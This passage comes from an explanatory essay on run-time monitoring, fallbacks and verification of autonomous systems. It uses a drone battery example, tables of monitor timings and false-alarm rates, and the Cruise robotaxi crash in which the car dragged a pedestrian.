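This affects ordinary requirements, such as that a drone must eventually return whenever an operator recalls it. If recalls can continue without end, no finite run can confirm or refute that requirement. Engineers can add a deadline, such as 40 minutes after each recall, so that a monitor can detect a violation. The deadline makes the requirement stricter, since a drone that takes 41 minutes to return now violates it.

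A monitor can also use a model to rule out some continuations. If the drone is in a field with an empty battery, the model implies that it will not return, so the monitor can report a failure instead of waiting forever. That verdict may be wrong if the model leaves out a possibility, such as somebody finding the drone and carrying it home.

Optimality raises a different problem because it depends on how plans that were never executed would have performed. Suppose the drone flies out along the road and uses 75 units for the whole mission. It wasted 5 units if the direct route was open, since a 70-unit plan was then available, but its plan may have been optimal if that route was closed. The drone's record of its flight can be identical in both cases, so analyzing that record cannot distinguish them. Fritz and McIlraith's monitor could test optimality only because the planner had stored the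 alternatives, which the monitor compared using the model's predictions.

### A battery check that passes when it should fail

The drone's battery check at the tower also depends on a prediction. A drone that arrives with 63 units passes, because the plan needs only 60. But it left with 100, so the flight out used 37 units instead of the planned 30. If the flight back also uses 37, the drone lands with 16.

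Repeating the check does not help much. After the photograph, the drone has 53 units and needs 50, so it passes the check again. On the way home it uses energy faster than predicted, and it has only 3 spare units to cover an excess that will reach 7. A continuous check would raise the alarm after three sevenths of the flight home. By then the drone has already used 10 units on the photograph. It would have landed with 26 units if it had skipped the photograph.

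The natural reply is to update the model during the flight. If the software replaces 30 with 37, the full plan needs 67 units at the tower and fails the check. Flying straight home needs 57 and passes. This is the right decision if the flight back resembles the flight out, but the measurement alone does not establish that. The extra 7 units could have several causes:

| Cause of the extra use | Energy for the flight back | Charge on landing, with the photograph | Charge on landing, without it |
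|---|---|---|---|
| A headwind that becomes a tailwind | 23 | 30 | 40 |
| A damaged rotor | 37 | 16 | 26 |
| Ice that keeps building up | 44 | 9 | 19 |

In the wind example, the original check was right, and the operator loses a photograph because of the update. Bride and colleagues' simulated underwater vehicle gave up a survey area after a similar update, and then the current subsided. In the ice example, even the updated check is too optimistic. It approves the flight home, and the drone lands 1 unit below its reserve.

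A planner could weigh the possible causes by probability, but somebody has to supply the probabilities. Fisher warns that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that we do not know how wrong. These models therefore provide weak evidence, especially for controllers in which a small error in the model can have a large effect.

Monitors like those from ModelPlex would raise an alarm if the drone used 37 units on a flight, because the model does not permit it. Leahy and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they argue that run-time monitors are not designed to recognize when a model no longer represents the system or its surroundings. But such an alarm does not identify the cause. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that can distinguish a machine operating outside its intended conditions from one whose model describes those conditions wrongly. The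 drone might be in a storm, in which case it should go home, or its model might contain a wrong energy figure, which will distort the plan for every later flight until someone corrects it.

### Detecting the danger in time

The taxi's braking before the impact reduced its speed by less than 1 km/h. Exponent concludes that the taxi might have been unable to avoid the woman even if it had reacted when the other car hit her. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's own calculation that the taxi would have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

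A rough calculation supports Koopman. When the other car hit the woman, the taxi was travelling at 7.9 m/s, and it covered about 23 m before it reached her. If it had reacted within half a second and braked at 5 m/s², it would have stopped within about 10 m. The taxi had time to stop, but its software had no condition that would have made it brake for a collision in the next lane.

A faster vehicle needs an earlier alarm because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, examined a crash in Philadelphia in which a driver was using partial automation at 116 km/h where the limit was 72. The car needed about 2.6 times as much road to stop as it would have needed at the limit. The NTSB found that at the speed limit, the collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

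The check also takes time, during which the vehicle keeps moving. The measurements in the table come from different computers and very different tasks, so they show only the range. The last column shows how far a car travels in that time at 30 km/h, about the speed of the taxi.

| Task | Measured by | Time | Distance at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one tool call against a set of rules | Kekatos and colleagues | 5 µs on average | 0.04 mm |
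| Verifying a driving plan with a fallback | Pek and Althoff | 13 to 26 ms | 11 to 22 cm |
| Validating a plan with VAL | Abdulaziz and Lammich | up to 0.63 s | 5 m |
| Finding a verified plan for five survey areas | Bride and colleagues | 291 s | 2.4 km |

The first two are fast enough for a car in traffic, and the last suits only a machine that can wait. A guarantee also requires knowing the longest possible running time, which measurements cannot establish. Schumann and He note that model checkers and other programs that search through discrete states typically have no bound on their running time. The best response is the one used in online verification, where the machine follows its last verified fallback if a check does not finish.

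### False alarms and missed alarms

Raising the alarm earlier leaves more time to act but produces more false alarms. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the drone's gauge reads below a threshold, and the gauge has normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 2 units. Of 10,000 flights, 100 reach the tower with 58 units, too little for the plan, and the other 9,900 arrive with 63, which is enough. The flight back uses 30 units in all of them.

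| Threshold | Missed alarms among 100 unsafe flights | False alarms among 9,900 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | about 660 |
| 62 | 2 | about 3,050 |
| 64 | fewer than 1 | about 6,850 |

At a threshold of 62, the monitor catches 98 of the 100 unsafe flights, but only about 3% of its alarms are justified. Most alarms are false because unsafe flights are rare. Operators may therefore start to ignore the alarms or switch the monitor off.

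Better observations can reduce both missed unsafe flights and false alarms. If the drone averages four independent readings, the standard deviation falls to 1 unit. A threshold of 61 then misses fewer than one unsafe flight on average and gives about 225 false alarms. But the extra readings take time, and averaging does not correct a gauge that always reads 5 units too high.

False alarms can also cause accidents. Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 vehicles of its US fleet because the vehicles might brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or another vehicle approached from behind, which increased the chance of a collision.

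Measured error rates are scarce. In the worst of Pek and Althoff's recorded drives, 54 of the 101 failed checks were false alarms. Missed alarms are harder to count because the monitor does not record them. Researchers usually find them only if an accident follows or if they created the violations themselves, as Kekatos and colleagues did.

### When no safe action is left

Suppose the drone needs 50 units to get home from the tower with its reserve intact, but reaches the tower with 45. A monitor can detect the shortfall at once, but the drone can then only choose the least bad option, such as flying home without taking the photograph and landing with 15 units.

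Online verification is the best answer to this problem, because the machine never starts a plan without a verified fallback. But the fallback is safe only while its assumptions hold. If another car throws a person into the lane, that person could easily land outside the area that Pek and Althoff's safety layer predicts, and the proof would no longer apply.

A human can also serve as the fallback. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, explain that safety assurance in aviation relies on transferring control from an automated function to a person, such as a pilot. Relying on a person is harder to justify when the automation is meant to reduce the crew.

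Remote staff can help only if the machine can wait for them. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for their guidance before moving. A stationary car can usually wait, but a drone with a failing battery may have to act before anyone responds.

### When the fallback does the harm

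The taxi's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so its fallback was a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not accept the position. The taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise says its own analysis found the same causes.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so a monitor that looked for faulty components would have detected no fault. The problem was in how the system was designed to handle the information its components received. Exponent also acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

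Engineers call the state the taxi was trying to reach a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that this is only a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and nothing guarantees that the risk is minimal. Reaching it can also be dangerous, as it was here.

A simpler fallback is to stop and stay put, as Cruise's software update would have made the taxi do in this crash, but stationary vehicles create risks too. Cruise's taxis had already been criticized for blocking traffic, and Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the decision to make them pull over so readily. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, an analysis by NHTSA, found that the vehicle was stopped in about 60% of crashes with automated driving engaged. This shows that other vehicles can still hit a stopped car, but it does not measure the danger of fallback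 stops, because many of these may have been ordinary stops, for example at traffic lights.

Experience on the road was unlikely to reveal the error in time. Cruise estimated that the error could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury to recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had previously driven just over 5 million miles in total without injuring a pedestrian. By the rule of three, 5 million miles without such an event rule out only rates above about one in 1.7 million miles. Someone would have had to look for the error deliberately, for instance by simulating collisions with people lying on the road.

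Run-time assurance still requires some verification in advance, because the monitor and the fallback must themselves be verified. Supporters can argue that both should be simple enough to verify thoroughly, which is a good reason to build systems that way. The choice of how to respond to a detected problem also needs advance verification. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor detects that a vehicle no longer slows down as quickly as it should, but the monitor alone cannot decide whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions.

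Leahy and colleagues also consider machines that update their own verification, for example by running new simulations after something has changed. They note that someone would then have to verify the program that makes these updates.

### Verifying the reasons for a decision

Fisher proposes that developers formally verify the component that makes the decisions, simulate, test or monitor the feedback controllers, and try out the whole system in practice. He wants them to verify why a system makes a decision as well as what it does. If the drone flies home, a monitor that records only its position and charge cannot show whether it did so because the battery was low or because of a programming error that happened to have the same result. In the second case, it may not fly home the next time the battery is low.

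Proving properties of an autonomous system's decisions requires a decision-making component with explicit beliefs and goals that a verifier can examine. Fisher would leave pattern recognition to machine learning, where such proofs are harder to obtain. A proof that the software always pulls over after a side collision would not have stopped Cruise's taxi from dragging the pedestrian, because the software had the wrong location for the impact. A requirement that the taxi must not move while a pedestrian is missing might have exposed the problem before the crash, if someone had thought to include it.
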